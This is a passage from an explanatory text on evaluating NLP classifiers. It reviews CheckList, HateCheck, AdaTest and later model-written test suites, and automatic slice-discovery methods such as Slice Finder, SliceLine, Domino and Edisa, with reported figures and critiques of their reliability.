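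This shows that a practised team can still find failures in a well-tested product within a day. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell how much the method contributed, since five hours of concentrated testing with outside help might have turned up new bugs under any method. *Beyond Accuracy* also doesn't say how many bugs the team found or later fixed.

The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with at least intermediate experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. Six got no guidance, six got short descriptions of the abilities, and six got the descriptions plus the templates and word suggestions. All could look at the validation data, and the researchers asked only for minimum functionality tests. The table gives averages per person.

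| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 3.4 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 ± 5.6 | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 198 ± 96 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 1.9 | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

People with the full set of tools found nearly three times as many serious bugs as people without guidance. The list of abilities accounted for 3.3 of the 4.0 extra bugs. The templates added only 0.7, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with six people per group. This small gain is a little surprising, since templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without them often tested the right idea with too few variations to see the model fail.

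Participants rated the severity of each bug they found from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use), with 3 meaning a bug worth investigating and fixing. Because people who have just spent two hours looking for failures may overrate their severity, the researchers had one new person rate the bugs again. The totals were nearly identical, which makes exaggeration by individual participants less likely. However, the new rater judged the same artificial examples and knew no more than the participants about how often real Quora users ask such questions.

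The comparison also somewhat favours the list. The researchers who chose the abilities had written tests that BERT failed in most of those categories, so the list directed people to places with bugs. Together, the two groups that had the list reproduced almost all of the researchers' minimum functionality tests and added some new ones. No group spent the two hours reading BERT's errors or slicing the validation data with some guidance, which would have been a fairer comparison. Counting bugs per test is also a problem, because several failed tests can come from one weakness.

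### Testing models that write their answers

CheckList was first applied to models that choose from a fixed set of answers. A model that writes text may have thousands of acceptable outputs, and no template can list them all. Ribeiro and Lundberg adapted the method in *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software* by checking properties of the output. Their example was an email assistant built on ChatGPT. When a user asks it to shorten a message, the result should have fewer characters and keep all the important information. A program can check the length, and a second call to a language model can check whether the important information is still there.

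Lundberg and Ribeiro tried this on 60 emails. The assistant lost important information in 8.3% of the emails it shortened. When it had to decline a message politely, it failed in 53.3% of cases, mostly because it wrote no reply. They also ran an invariance test, which needed no labels. They used two slightly different wordings to ask for the action items in an email and compared the resulting lists, which differed in meaning for 16.7% of the emails.

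The automatic grader now also has to be reliable, especially when it reports a failure. If 8.3% of the shortened emails lose information, and the grader catches all of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, more than a third of the reported failures will be false. Lundberg and Ribeiro consider false failures worse than a few missed ones, since no set of tests is complete anyway.

They also changed their view of where testing should begin. CheckList assumed that developers know what people will use the system for, and in hindsight they call this assumption "terrible". While testing the email assistant, they asked ChatGPT to suggest uses for it, and one suggestion was generating ideas for replies. They hadn't thought of that, although they were using ChatGPT to generate ideas at the time.

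## Do written tests predict failures on real text, and do current models still fail them?

A model's failure rate on a written test doesn't show how often the model fails in use, because nobody knows how often users write sentences like those in the test. The rate also depends on who wrote the test.

### Five authors test the same model

In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (2021), Bhatt, Jain and colleagues at Microsoft used CheckList to test an in-house classifier for offensive content. The classifier had an F1 of 79.9% on 10,000 labelled examples. Five people separately wrote 18 to 25 templates each from the same guidelines. The classifier's failure rates on the five resulting sets of test cases were 38.0%, 20.1%, 28.2%, 26.4% and 34.1%, so the choice of template writer could nearly double the reported rate.

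The five results vary too much for sampling error to explain if every sentence counts as a separate case. The first set expanded to about 83,000 sentences, and the researchers kept about 33,000 for testing. With that many independent cases, the standard error would be under 0.3 percentage points. The five results have a standard deviation of 7 points, what you would expect from samples of only about 43 independent sentences. Part of the spread comes from differences in coverage (one author wrote nothing about unsafe content, such as how to make drugs), but most sentences from a template are also near-copies of one another, so they aren't independent.

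Survey statisticians have a correction for samples that come in clusters like this. With n cases in total, m cases per template and a correlation ρ between the results of two cases from the same template,

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, 500 cases from one template count as about 2 independent cases, while 20 templates with 25 cases each count as about 38. The remedy is to write more templates with fewer cases in each, and to calculate error bars by resampling whole templates instead of sentences.

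Small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested two small sentiment classifiers, both over 90% accurate on SST-2, on different ways of denying that something is awful. The figures are accuracies, with "positive" as the expected answer.

| Sentence | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| This book is not awful. | 99.8% | 100.0% |
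| I don't think this book is awful. | 46.9% | 70.5% |
| I don't find anything awful to say about this book. | 38.3% | 100.0% |
| I can't find anything awful to say about this book. | 6.0% | 91.5% |

An evaluator who used only the first template would have concluded that both models understand negation. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports that slight rewordings also changed the size of a measured bias, and sometimes its direction, on four tasks.

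The people who wrote templates for Bhatt and colleagues found the work hard. They wrote five to seven templates an hour, needed between half a day and two days to finish a set, and couldn't tell which templates were good without seeing the model's answers. They also said people disagree about what is offensive, even with written guidelines.

Another weakness of the study is that the researchers asked only for offensive sentences, so a classifier that called everything offensive would have passed every test. They left out harmless text partly because it follows no pattern that fits a template.

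### HateCheck: choosing the tests and checking the answers

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) took more care over both coverage and labels. HateCheck is a suite of tests for models that detect hate speech, defined as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets of it. Several complained that moderation systems remove counter-speech, in which someone quotes a hateful statement to condemn it.

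This gave 59 candidate "functionalities", meaning kinds of text that a model should classify correctly. The researchers kept 29, dropping those that needed context beyond a single English text and those whose right answer people disagree about, such as jokes. Eighteen of the 29 cover hateful text, and the other 11 cover harmless text that resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

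The researchers wrote 3,901 cases, most of them from 460 templates with a blank for one of seven groups, so a typical template yields about seven or eight cases. Five trained annotators judged each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. The researchers removed the 22 cases with less agreement, along with all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728. The labels are about as reliable as hate speech labels can be, but only because the suite leaves out the cases that people disagree about.

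They then tested two BERT models that they had trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. On held-out tweets, the BERT models had macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and for harmless text) of 70.8 and 70.3, close to the best results at the time. The table shows accuracy on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct answer | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
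|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open expression of hatred | hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate that uses a negation ("… lives do not matter") | hateful | 85.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | harmless | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Reclaimed slurs | harmless | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
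| Insults to non-protected groups, such as artists | harmless | 35.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 98.4% |

Perspective scored very high on the first negation test and very low on the second, while SiftNinja did the reverse. Both averaged about 50% over the two tests, and the BERT models averaged 49% and 36%. A model that gave every sentence the same answer would average 50%. None of the four could tell hateful negation from harmless negation, and they differed mainly in how readily they called a text hateful.

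Like other aggregate metrics, HateCheck's overall score is a poor summary of a model's performance. Hateful cases make up 68.8% of the suite, so a model that flagged every case as hateful would get that score and beat both BERT models, which scored 63.2% and 60.2%.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. Röttger and colleagues point out that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. They recommend using HateCheck to supplement held-out data from real platforms, not to replace it.

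### AdaTest: a language model proposes, a person decides

Interviews widen a test suite's coverage once, when somebody designs the suite. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, widened coverage continuously with AdaTest by having a language model write tests and a person decide which to keep.

1. The user opens a topic, such as negated praise, with a few tests.
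2. The tool puts about seven of these tests into a prompt, and a language model (GPT-3 in the experiments) writes typically 25 to 150 more.
3. The tool runs the new tests on the model under examination and sorts them by how badly it fails.
4. The user reads only the top few, rejects those with a wrong expectation, and sorts the rest into topics.
5. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, which steers the suggestions towards more failures.

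In one session, a commercial sentiment classifier gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. Later suggestions included "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which scored 0.28, and the same complaint about Thai escargot, which scored 0.6. The last was "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier called positive with 94% confidence. Few people would have got from the first sentence to the last without the suggestions.

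Ribeiro and Lundberg had ten people with a background in language processing test this classifier and GPT-2, an early text generator, in eight-minute sessions. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, and only once did a participant find fewer. On some of the topics, the 2020 CheckList tests had found failure rates of 4% and 0% for the same product, but the participants still found plenty of failures, including "I really like this place", which the classifier called neutral.

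The fivefold gain is in how fast people find failures. AdaTest can't estimate how common failures are, because it searches for sentences that fail and hides most of those that pass. The researchers removed near-duplicates before counting, but many of the remaining failures may have the same cause.

In a second experiment, 24 people without technical training, half of them progressive and half conservative, looked for harmless political statements that Perspective classified as toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an interface that showed only Perspective's predictions. Everyone used the plain interface first, so practice explains some of the difference, but the researchers estimate that it accounts for at most a factor of 2.5. Six other people then checked whether they could see themselves posting the statements. They accepted half as many when the writer was imitating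 someone from the other political side. Even when a language model suggests more sentences, people may still be poor judges of what members of a group they don't belong to would write.

The debugging loop begins once the user has enough failures. The user trains the model further on the failed tests, then reruns the testing loop, because fixes often overcorrect. After training on neutral statements about immigration, for instance, one model also labeled "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. Further rounds find and correct such mistakes. On the duplicate-question task, Ribeiro and Lundberg compared this process with training on CheckList's templated cases. They tested both approaches on PAWS, a difficult set of sentence pairs unlike the training data. Accuracy rose from 44.4% to 53.8% with AdaTest and fell to 32.9% with the templates.

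### Who checks the tests that a language model writes?

In AdaTest, a person approves every test. Other researchers have let language models write whole test suites and checked only a sample, which saves labour but leaves doubt about whether the tests are valid.

Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) considered HateCheck's sentences too simple and generic, so for *GPT-HateCheck* they had GPT-3.5 write new ones for 24 of HateCheck's functionalities. A second model checked whether each message fitted its description and filtered out about a fifth. People then judged the messages about trans people and those about no protected group. They agreed with the intended label on 92.7% of the messages that passed the filter, compared with 91.5% without the filter. An expert found that 88.6% tested the intended functionality.

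Jin and colleagues ran HateBERT, a strong hate speech detector of the time, on both suites. It did worse on the new messages in 10 of the 13 hateful categories but better in 7 of the 11 harmless ones. The new hateful messages often contain no slurs or swear words, and HateBERT flagged GPT-3.5's text less often, whether or not it was hateful. HateBERT therefore looks too strict on the old suite and too lenient on the new one, although both are meant to test the same abilities.

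A detector's accuracy also depends on which language model wrote the text. *HateBench* (2025) tested detectors on text from several models. The detector Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of the harmless texts by GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those by GPT-4. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent check, adapted HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Three native speakers judged each of 16,415 cases made from translated templates, and the researchers kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and saw no other problem. A language model wrote another 19,802 cases, of which native speakers checked only 400. The average score for whether a case tested the intended functionality ranged from 0.47 in Indonesian to 0.70 in Thai. With scores that low,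 a failure rate labelled "negation" may be a poor measure of how a model handles negation, because many of the cases may test something else, as when a slicing function puts many false members in a slice.

OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the comparison, scored lower on the machine-written cases. Ng and colleagues attribute the drop to their more varied and natural language, but wrong labels may be the simpler explanation. The next table compares the drop with the native speakers' average score for whether the machine-written cases were labeled correctly.

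| Language | Label score, machine-written cases | Drop in o3's F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Indonesian | 0.83 | 7.5 |
| Thai | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| Vietnamese | 0.91 | 2.7 |

Languages with worse labels had larger drops. Four languages are too few to confirm this pattern, but an evaluator should rule out bad labels before calling a test hard.

Tests written by newer models still need checking, at least when the tests are for software. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 wrote test suites from a specification alone. Only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted a correct program written by people. Fable 5's suites were the most likely to accept the correct program, but they caught only 13% of the wrong ones, a figure based on seven projects. *TestPrism* (2026) traces bad tests of this kind to three causes: missing inputs,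 faulty checks and errors in the test's own code. For example, a poker test never compared a low straight with three of a kind, so a program that misread the straight passed. Short sentences are easier to label than programs are to test, so these rates don't carry over directly to CheckList-style suites.

### Which old failures remain?

On the translated templates, o3 scored an F1 of 80 to 89 across the four languages. Ng and colleagues found that the twelve models they tested mostly recognised threats, slurs and other open hatred. The models also usually distinguished hate speech from abuse of objects and non-protected people, whereas one of the 2020 BERT models had wrongly flagged most insults to non-protected people.

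The models scored lowest on counter-speech, and negated hate was still difficult for them. Further training on hate speech from social media improved the open models' accuracy on counter-speech, but it often stayed below 50%. Models in 2026 therefore still made two of the mistakes that HateCheck exposed in 2020, though in languages with less training data than English. These results describe the twelve models as a group, and o3 may well have done better than the rest.

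SEAHateCheck leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no close equivalent in these languages. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined them in English, using 300 posts that contain one of three slurs. Nearly half come from Twitter, and most of the others from a dataset that people wrote to fool classifiers. Members of the communities the slurs target had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Chance and Chang compared the majority judgement with the answers of GPT-4o, three other general-purpose models, four moderation models and Perspective.

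Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard, another moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

Some of these results make the models look worse than they should. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, and the annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually can't know. The expected answers are also less settled than HateCheck's. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which introduced the posts, told annotators to judge from their lived experience, and the dataset keeps each person's answer without marking any as correct.

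Explaining the rule to the model didn't reliably help. Chance and Chang gave ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, an added statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation. Its F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any model. But the statement lowered its violation scores for both derogatory and reclaimed posts, so the model had mostly become more lenient.

These studies don't show how the best models of late 2026 would do. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3 from 2025, and there seem to be no published HateCheck results for their newest successors. The failures on counter-speech and reclaimed slurs are recent enough to justify running the tests on a new model, but they don't justify assuming it will fail them.

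### Do the failures carry over to real text?

Few studies have compared a test suite's failure rates with error rates on matching real text. The closest large comparison concerns bias. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested whether a model's judgement of a sentence changes when only the name in it changes, for example from one politician to another. They calculated each name's bias score both on templates written by GPT-5.1 and on real sentences from news, tweets and other sources with the original name removed. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 over five comparisons in three languages. For an instruction-tuned version, it fell to 0.80 for companies in English.

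These high correlations suggest that a large and varied set of templates can show which names a model favours, but they don't show that failure rates match. The researchers standardised the scores within each sentence, so a bias twice as strong on templates as on real text could still give a correlation near 1. They also had GPT-5.1 rewrite some of the real sentences to remove revealing details, which may have made them more like the templates. They used about 1,000 templates per task, far more than most people write by hand.

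Reclaimed slurs offer a smaller piece of evidence that written tests predict failures on real text. In HateCheck's 2020 results, Perspective, SiftNinja and one of the BERT models correctly classified 73% to 100% of the reclaimed uses of a slur for women, but none of the reclaimed uses of the n-word. However, each slur had only 15 to 19 sentences, and the other BERT model did well on both slurs. Six years later, Chance and Chang tested different models on many real posts and found the same order. Agreement with the community was highest for the slur for women, and for the n-word it was below chance in nearly every system.

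A more practical check is to fix the failure and see whether accuracy on real text rises, as it should if the failure matters in use. Bhatt and colleagues retrained their classifier with sentences from the first author's templates. Failures on held-out sentences from the same templates fell from 38% to 4%. They also fell on every other author's set, including from 28.2% to 5.7% on the third, so the weakness wasn't limited to one person's wording. But F1 on the 10,000 labelled examples went from 79.9% to 79.8%. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the labelled examples contained too few sentences of this kind to reveal the problem. The result is equally consistent with the problem being too rare in ordinary use to matter much.

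AdaTest had the opposite result at a software company whose model identifies tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write training sentences to fix them. One member then spent about three hours in AdaTest's debugging loop. On two newly labelled datasets from sources the team had not trained on, the original model had F1 scores of 51.4 and 54.4. Training on the GPT-3 sentences raised these scores to 65.6 and 66.0, and AdaTest raised them to 77.3 and 76.5.

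The choice of test data may explain much of the disagreement. Microsoft's classifier had learned from 481,000 examples, and its labelled test set resembled them, so training on unusual sentences could add little. The task detector was tested on text from unfamiliar sources, where almost any varied training data might have helped. Neither study sorted the real errors by type to check whether the tests had predicted the ones that disappeared.

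## How can failing slices be found when nobody has named them?

A slicing function or a template starts with somebody's guess about where a model might fail, such as "negation" or "comments about Muslims". Slice discovery is an automatic search for error slices that nobody has named.

There are usually too many possible slices to check by hand. Suppose a company records ten properties of each customer message, such as language, product and length, and each property has five possible values. There are 50 slices with one condition ("in French"), 1,125 with two ("in French, about refunds") and 15,000 with three. A slice can set each property to one of its five values or leave it open, so there are 6¹⁰ − 1, or about 60 million, slices with at least one condition. Checking them all at one minute each would take one person about 115 years without a break.

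A search must also restrict what counts as a slice. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that any imperfect classifier does badly on the group of examples it gets wrong. Its error rate on that group is 100%, but this doesn't help a developer predict which new examples will fail. Discovery methods therefore accept only groups whose examples have something else in common, such as recorded properties, similar meaning or a description that a language model can write.

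Automatic search still requires labels, because most of these methods use data on which answers were wrong. The slice with a 0.5% share and a 40% error rate contributes only about two errors to 1,000 random labels, too few for any algorithm to distinguish a pattern from a coincidence. With 40,000 labels, it would contribute about 80 errors alongside 2,400 others, which may be enough for a search to detect a pattern. *GH-ESD* (2025), a discovery method for image models, has the same limit, because statistical analysis may miss a failure that is underrepresented in the evaluation data.

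### Searching combinations of recorded properties

Chung and colleagues, whose census example showed why a slice should be compared with the rest of the data, built a tool called Slice Finder. It needs a table of features, the correct answers and the model's predictions. In Slice Finder, a slice is a combination of conditions on the features, such as "country is Germany and gender is male". The tool turns numbers such as age into ranges first. It returns up to k slices, where the user chooses k, and each must meet three requirements:

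- The effect size, a measure of how much worse the model does inside the slice than outside, reaches a threshold set by the user.
- The difference is statistically significant.
- No simpler slice, made by dropping some of the conditions, meets the first two requirements.

The formula for the effect size is

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

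The effect size is the gap divided by the typical spread of the losses, so a value of 1 means the two groups differ by one standard deviation. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the gap is the lift. For the CivilComments slice about Black people, with an error rate of 25% inside and about 6.4% outside, the effect size is 0.53. The formula doesn't include the number of examples, so a tiny group can reach a high value by luck. The tool therefore also tests for significance and uses a procedure called alpha-investing to limit false discoveries.

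The search starts with broad slices and narrows them one condition at a time:

1. Form every slice with one condition and compute its effect size.
2. Test those that reach the threshold for significance, starting with the largest, and report the ones that pass.
3. Add one more condition to each remaining slice, skipping any combination that lies inside a slice already reported.
4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the new slices until there are k results or nothing left to try.

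Suppose the data record whether a message came from a phone, whether it is in French or English, and whether it contains a negation. The search finds that the model does badly on phone messages and reports them. It then tries French messages with a negation and English messages with a negation. If the model also does badly on the French ones and the user asked for two slices, the search stops. It never checks phone messages with a negation, although the model might fail on nearly all of them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticise this rule because it can hide the slices with the largest errors.

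On 30,000 census records, with a threshold of 0.4, Slice Finder returned these five slices for the model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000:

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married to a civilian | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of $3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of $4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

The first three rows are probably one finding. Husbands and wives together number 13,869, or 99% as many as the people in the first row. The rule against redundant slices doesn't catch this because it compares the wording of the conditions, not the people who meet them. The effect-size threshold also matters. A search with a threshold of 0.4 leaves out people with doctorates, whose effect size was 0.33, even though their average loss was 0.56, compared with 0.35 overall.

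Slice Finder can also train a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two to separate weak parts from strong ones. A tree can be faster when the user wants only a few slices, but its slices never overlap. They can also become very specific: two of the tree's five census slices held seven and five people. To compare the methods, Chung and colleagues planted weaknesses by choosing random slices and flipping each label in them with a probability of 50%. The search through combinations recovered the planted slices more accurately than the tree.

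### An exact search that leaves out rare slices

Slice Finder stops once it has enough results, so it can't promise that they are the worst ones. SliceLine, the method of Sagadeeva and Boehm, does guarantee the top K slices according to a score. It needs a table of features and the size of the model's error on each example. With n for the number of examples,

score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

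The first part raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for a small slice. The user sets the weight α between 0 and 1, and SliceLine returns only slices with a score above zero.

SliceLine saves time by discarding many slices at once. Adding a condition to a slice can't increase its size or its number of errors. Suppose the overall error rate is 6.5% and the smallest permitted slice has 60 examples. If the model gets only three French messages wrong, every permitted slice within the French messages has an error rate of at most 3/60 = 5%, which is below the average. SliceLine can drop all of these slices without scanning the data again.

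The formula penalizes rare slices heavily. If α is 0.5, the score is positive only when the slice contains more errors than the whole dataset, which is impossible, so α has to be higher. For the comments about Black people, which make up 0.8% of the sample and have 3.85 times the overall error rate, α would have to exceed about 0.978. Even then, SliceLine would leave them out by default, because its minimum slice size is the larger of 32 examples or 1% of the data. In a sample of 6,000 comments, the minimum is 60, and this slice has 48. A user can lower the minimum, but then the search can discard fewer combinations and has to evaluate more.

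Both methods can find only weaknesses that the recorded features describe. Census data come with such features, but somebody has to compute them for text, for example by counting words or detecting negations. The same is true of images. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to properties such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. If a model fails on sarcasm and no column records sarcasm, the search may return "short messages" because they are more often sarcastic, or it may return nothing.

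### Why a fast search can't promise to find the worst group

Kearns and colleagues studied the search problem as a fairness problem. In their example, half of a population is black and half white, half of each group is male, and a classifier approves exactly the black men and the white women. The classifier looks fair when race and gender are checked separately, because it approves 50% of each race and 50% of each gender, but it approves all black men and no black women.

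A decision tree that splits on one feature at a time would miss the same pattern in a model's errors, since neither race nor gender alone separates good results from bad ones. Slice Finder would find the pattern at the second level of its search, where it combines conditions. But a weakness might appear only when five or ten conditions hold together. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵈ groups, so 18 attributes give 262,144 groups and 40 give about a trillion.

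Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst group without checking every group is as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best rule when none fits perfectly. The two problems are linked because the simple rule that best predicts a classifier's mistakes from people's attributes, such as "young and female and unmarried", also picks out a group where those mistakes are concentrated. Theorists have shown that agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for rules that only join conditions with "and", so we shouldn't expect an algorithm that is always fast and always finds the worst group.

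This is consistent with SliceLine's guarantee, because SliceLine always finds the top slices by its own score but may take extremely long on unfavourable data. Its minimum slice size and a limit on the number of conditions keep the search manageable but exclude some slices. Searching is easy when a slice can have at most two conditions, since the customer-message example has only 1,125 pairs.

Data is less of an obstacle than computation. According to Kearns and colleagues, estimating an average to a given precision for all 2ᵈ groups defined by d attributes takes an amount of data proportional to d. Doubling the number of attributes therefore squares the number of groups but only doubles the data needed. However, the precision of an error rate estimated within a tiny group still depends on how many of its members are in the data.

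Developers often succeed with quick methods such as regression on learning problems that, like this one, are hard in the worst case. Because finding weak groups is equivalent to predicting the model's mistakes, a method that predicts the mistakes well on a particular dataset will also find the weak groups there. Kearns and colleagues did this for false positives on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, using simple regression to look for groups defined by a weighted sum of the attributes. Such groups are harder to explain to a developer than "French messages with a negation".

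### Grouping examples by meaning and by error

If nobody has recorded any properties, a search can start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. An algorithm can cluster nearby texts, and the evaluator can compute the error rate in each cluster.

Clustering examples by similarity works poorly for finding unnamed failing slices. When Chung and colleagues clustered census and credit-card records this way, the clusters had an average effect size of around zero. Similar examples don't necessarily fail together, and a cluster with a mixture of properties is hard to describe.

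Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, dealt with the first problem by including the errors in the clustering. Domino needs an embedding of each example, its correct label and the model's prediction. It assumes that the data consist of a fixed number of hidden groups. Each group has a centre and a spread in the space of embeddings, a typical mix of labels and a typical mix of predictions. How well an example fits a group is

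P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)ᵞ × P(prediction | group)ᵞ

where the bar means "given" and the exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with meaning. The algorithm starts with rough groups, calculates how likely each example is to belong to each of them, updates the groups accordingly, and repeats.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and both contain comments about religion, 90% of them harmless. The toxicity classifier flags 80% of the comments in A and 5% of those in B. Suppose also that one harmless comment was flagged, and that its meaning fits B 100 times better than A. The classifier's prediction for that comment fits A 16 times better than B. The comment goes to B when γ is 1, but when γ is 2 the factor of 16 is squared to 256, so the comment goes to A. A high γ therefore groups errors of the same kind even when they have little else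 in common, while a low γ produces coherent topics on which the model may perform well.

Domino also suggests a name for each group. It averages the embeddings of the group's members, subtracts the average embedding of their class, and picks the phrase with the closest embedding from a list of thousands. For images, this requires embedding pictures and text in the same space.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases where they knew the weak slice, because they had either trained a model to have it or simulated one that did. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When naming slices of everyday photographs, it ranked the right name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

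These figures are for photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, not text. The scoring is also generous in some ways. It counts only the ten examples that fit a group best, so a group can score well and still miss most of the slice. The score is also based on whichever of Domino's groups best matches the planted slice, but a developer would have to work out which group to examine. The rare slices the researchers planted made up 1% to 10% of their class, so the results may not hold for rarer ones.

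A much simpler method beat Domino's clustering on photographs where the weakness came from a misleading correlation, like the necktie detector that relied on glasses. It sorted the examples by label and prediction, for example putting all false alarms in one group. If most false alarms have the same cause, a person may need only a list of them to find it.

### How well does clustering work on text?

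*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to text classification. Its method, Edisa, replaces the label with the distance between the label and the model's prediction. If a comment is toxic and the model gives it a 20% probability of being toxic, the distance is 0.8. Edisa can therefore separate confident mistakes from borderline ones. It learns its groups from labelled examples, marks those with low accuracy as error slices, and then assigns new, unlabelled examples to the groups. The researchers found Edisa easier to tune than Domino.

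Their benchmark, DEIm, has three parts: finding examples the model gets wrong, explaining what they have in common, and improving the model's results. For the first part, they trained three language models of the time on nine classification datasets and used each method to pick out likely errors among unlabelled examples. The table shows the percentage of chosen examples that the model got wrong, averaged over the nine datasets.

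| Model under test | Edisa | Domino | Least confident predictions | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.6% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.1% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 54.1% | 37.7% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

For ELECTRA, Hua and colleagues report averages of 51.2% for Edisa and 47.3% for the least confident predictions, but averaging their figures for the individual datasets gives the values above.

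Edisa clearly outperformed Domino, but it had a smaller advantage, between 5 and 12 points, over simply selecting the predictions in which the model was least confident. For RoBERTa, this simple method did slightly better than Edisa on three of the nine datasets. It also needs no labelled examples, which Edisa and Domino both need to learn their groups, but it doesn't show what the errors have in common.

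The models in this test made unusually many mistakes. BERT was wrong on about 24% of random question pairs from Quora, while the BERT in the CheckList experiments was wrong on 9%. Clustering is easier when there are more errors to learn from. Hua and colleagues suggest that Edisa did worse on ELECTRA, the strongest of the three models, because ELECTRA made fewer errors. This would be a bigger problem with current models. Hua and colleagues also recommend a labelled set at least twice as large as the set to be searched.

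The results also depend heavily on the settings. When Edisa compressed each embedding to 128 numbers on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, it chose 38 sentences, and BERT got 63% of them wrong. With 64 numbers, that share fell to 44%. With 256, Edisa chose only four sentences, and BERT got one wrong. The researchers had picked their settings using this dataset.

DEIm explains a group by comparing its members with the other examples on 38 linguistic features, such as negation, sentence length and mentions of gender. In CoLA, for example, one group of errors contained sentences like "That's a most kind answer that I ever heard", which BERT accepted as grammatical. The clustering can start without named properties, but the explanations still come from a list that people wrote, so a group whose shared weakness falls outside the 38 features stays unlabelled.

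The groups also contained many examples that didn't belong. Hua and colleagues mixed errors that shared one feature with an equal number of random examples and tested whether the methods would group those errors together. Across the datasets, Edisa recovered 59% of them, but they made up only 19% of the examples in its error slices. Domino's figures were 54% and 19%. The 19% figures are hard to explain, because the description implies that these errors made up half of the data, so a random choice would reach 50%. The researchers may have computed precision in some other way.

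One way DEIm improves results is by reversing the model's answer on each chosen example. In two-way classification, this helps if the model is wrong on more than half of them. On CoLA, BERT was wrong on 24 of the 38 chosen sentences, so reversing all 38 would correct 24 answers and make 14 wrong. The net gain is 10 out of 1,043 sentences, or about one percentage point.

*CASPER* (2026) notes that Edisa is limited to classification and to models that only read text, such as BERT. An assistant that writes its answers has no fixed set of labels to measure a distance from, so someone would first have to grade each answer as right or wrong.

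### Asking a language model where to look

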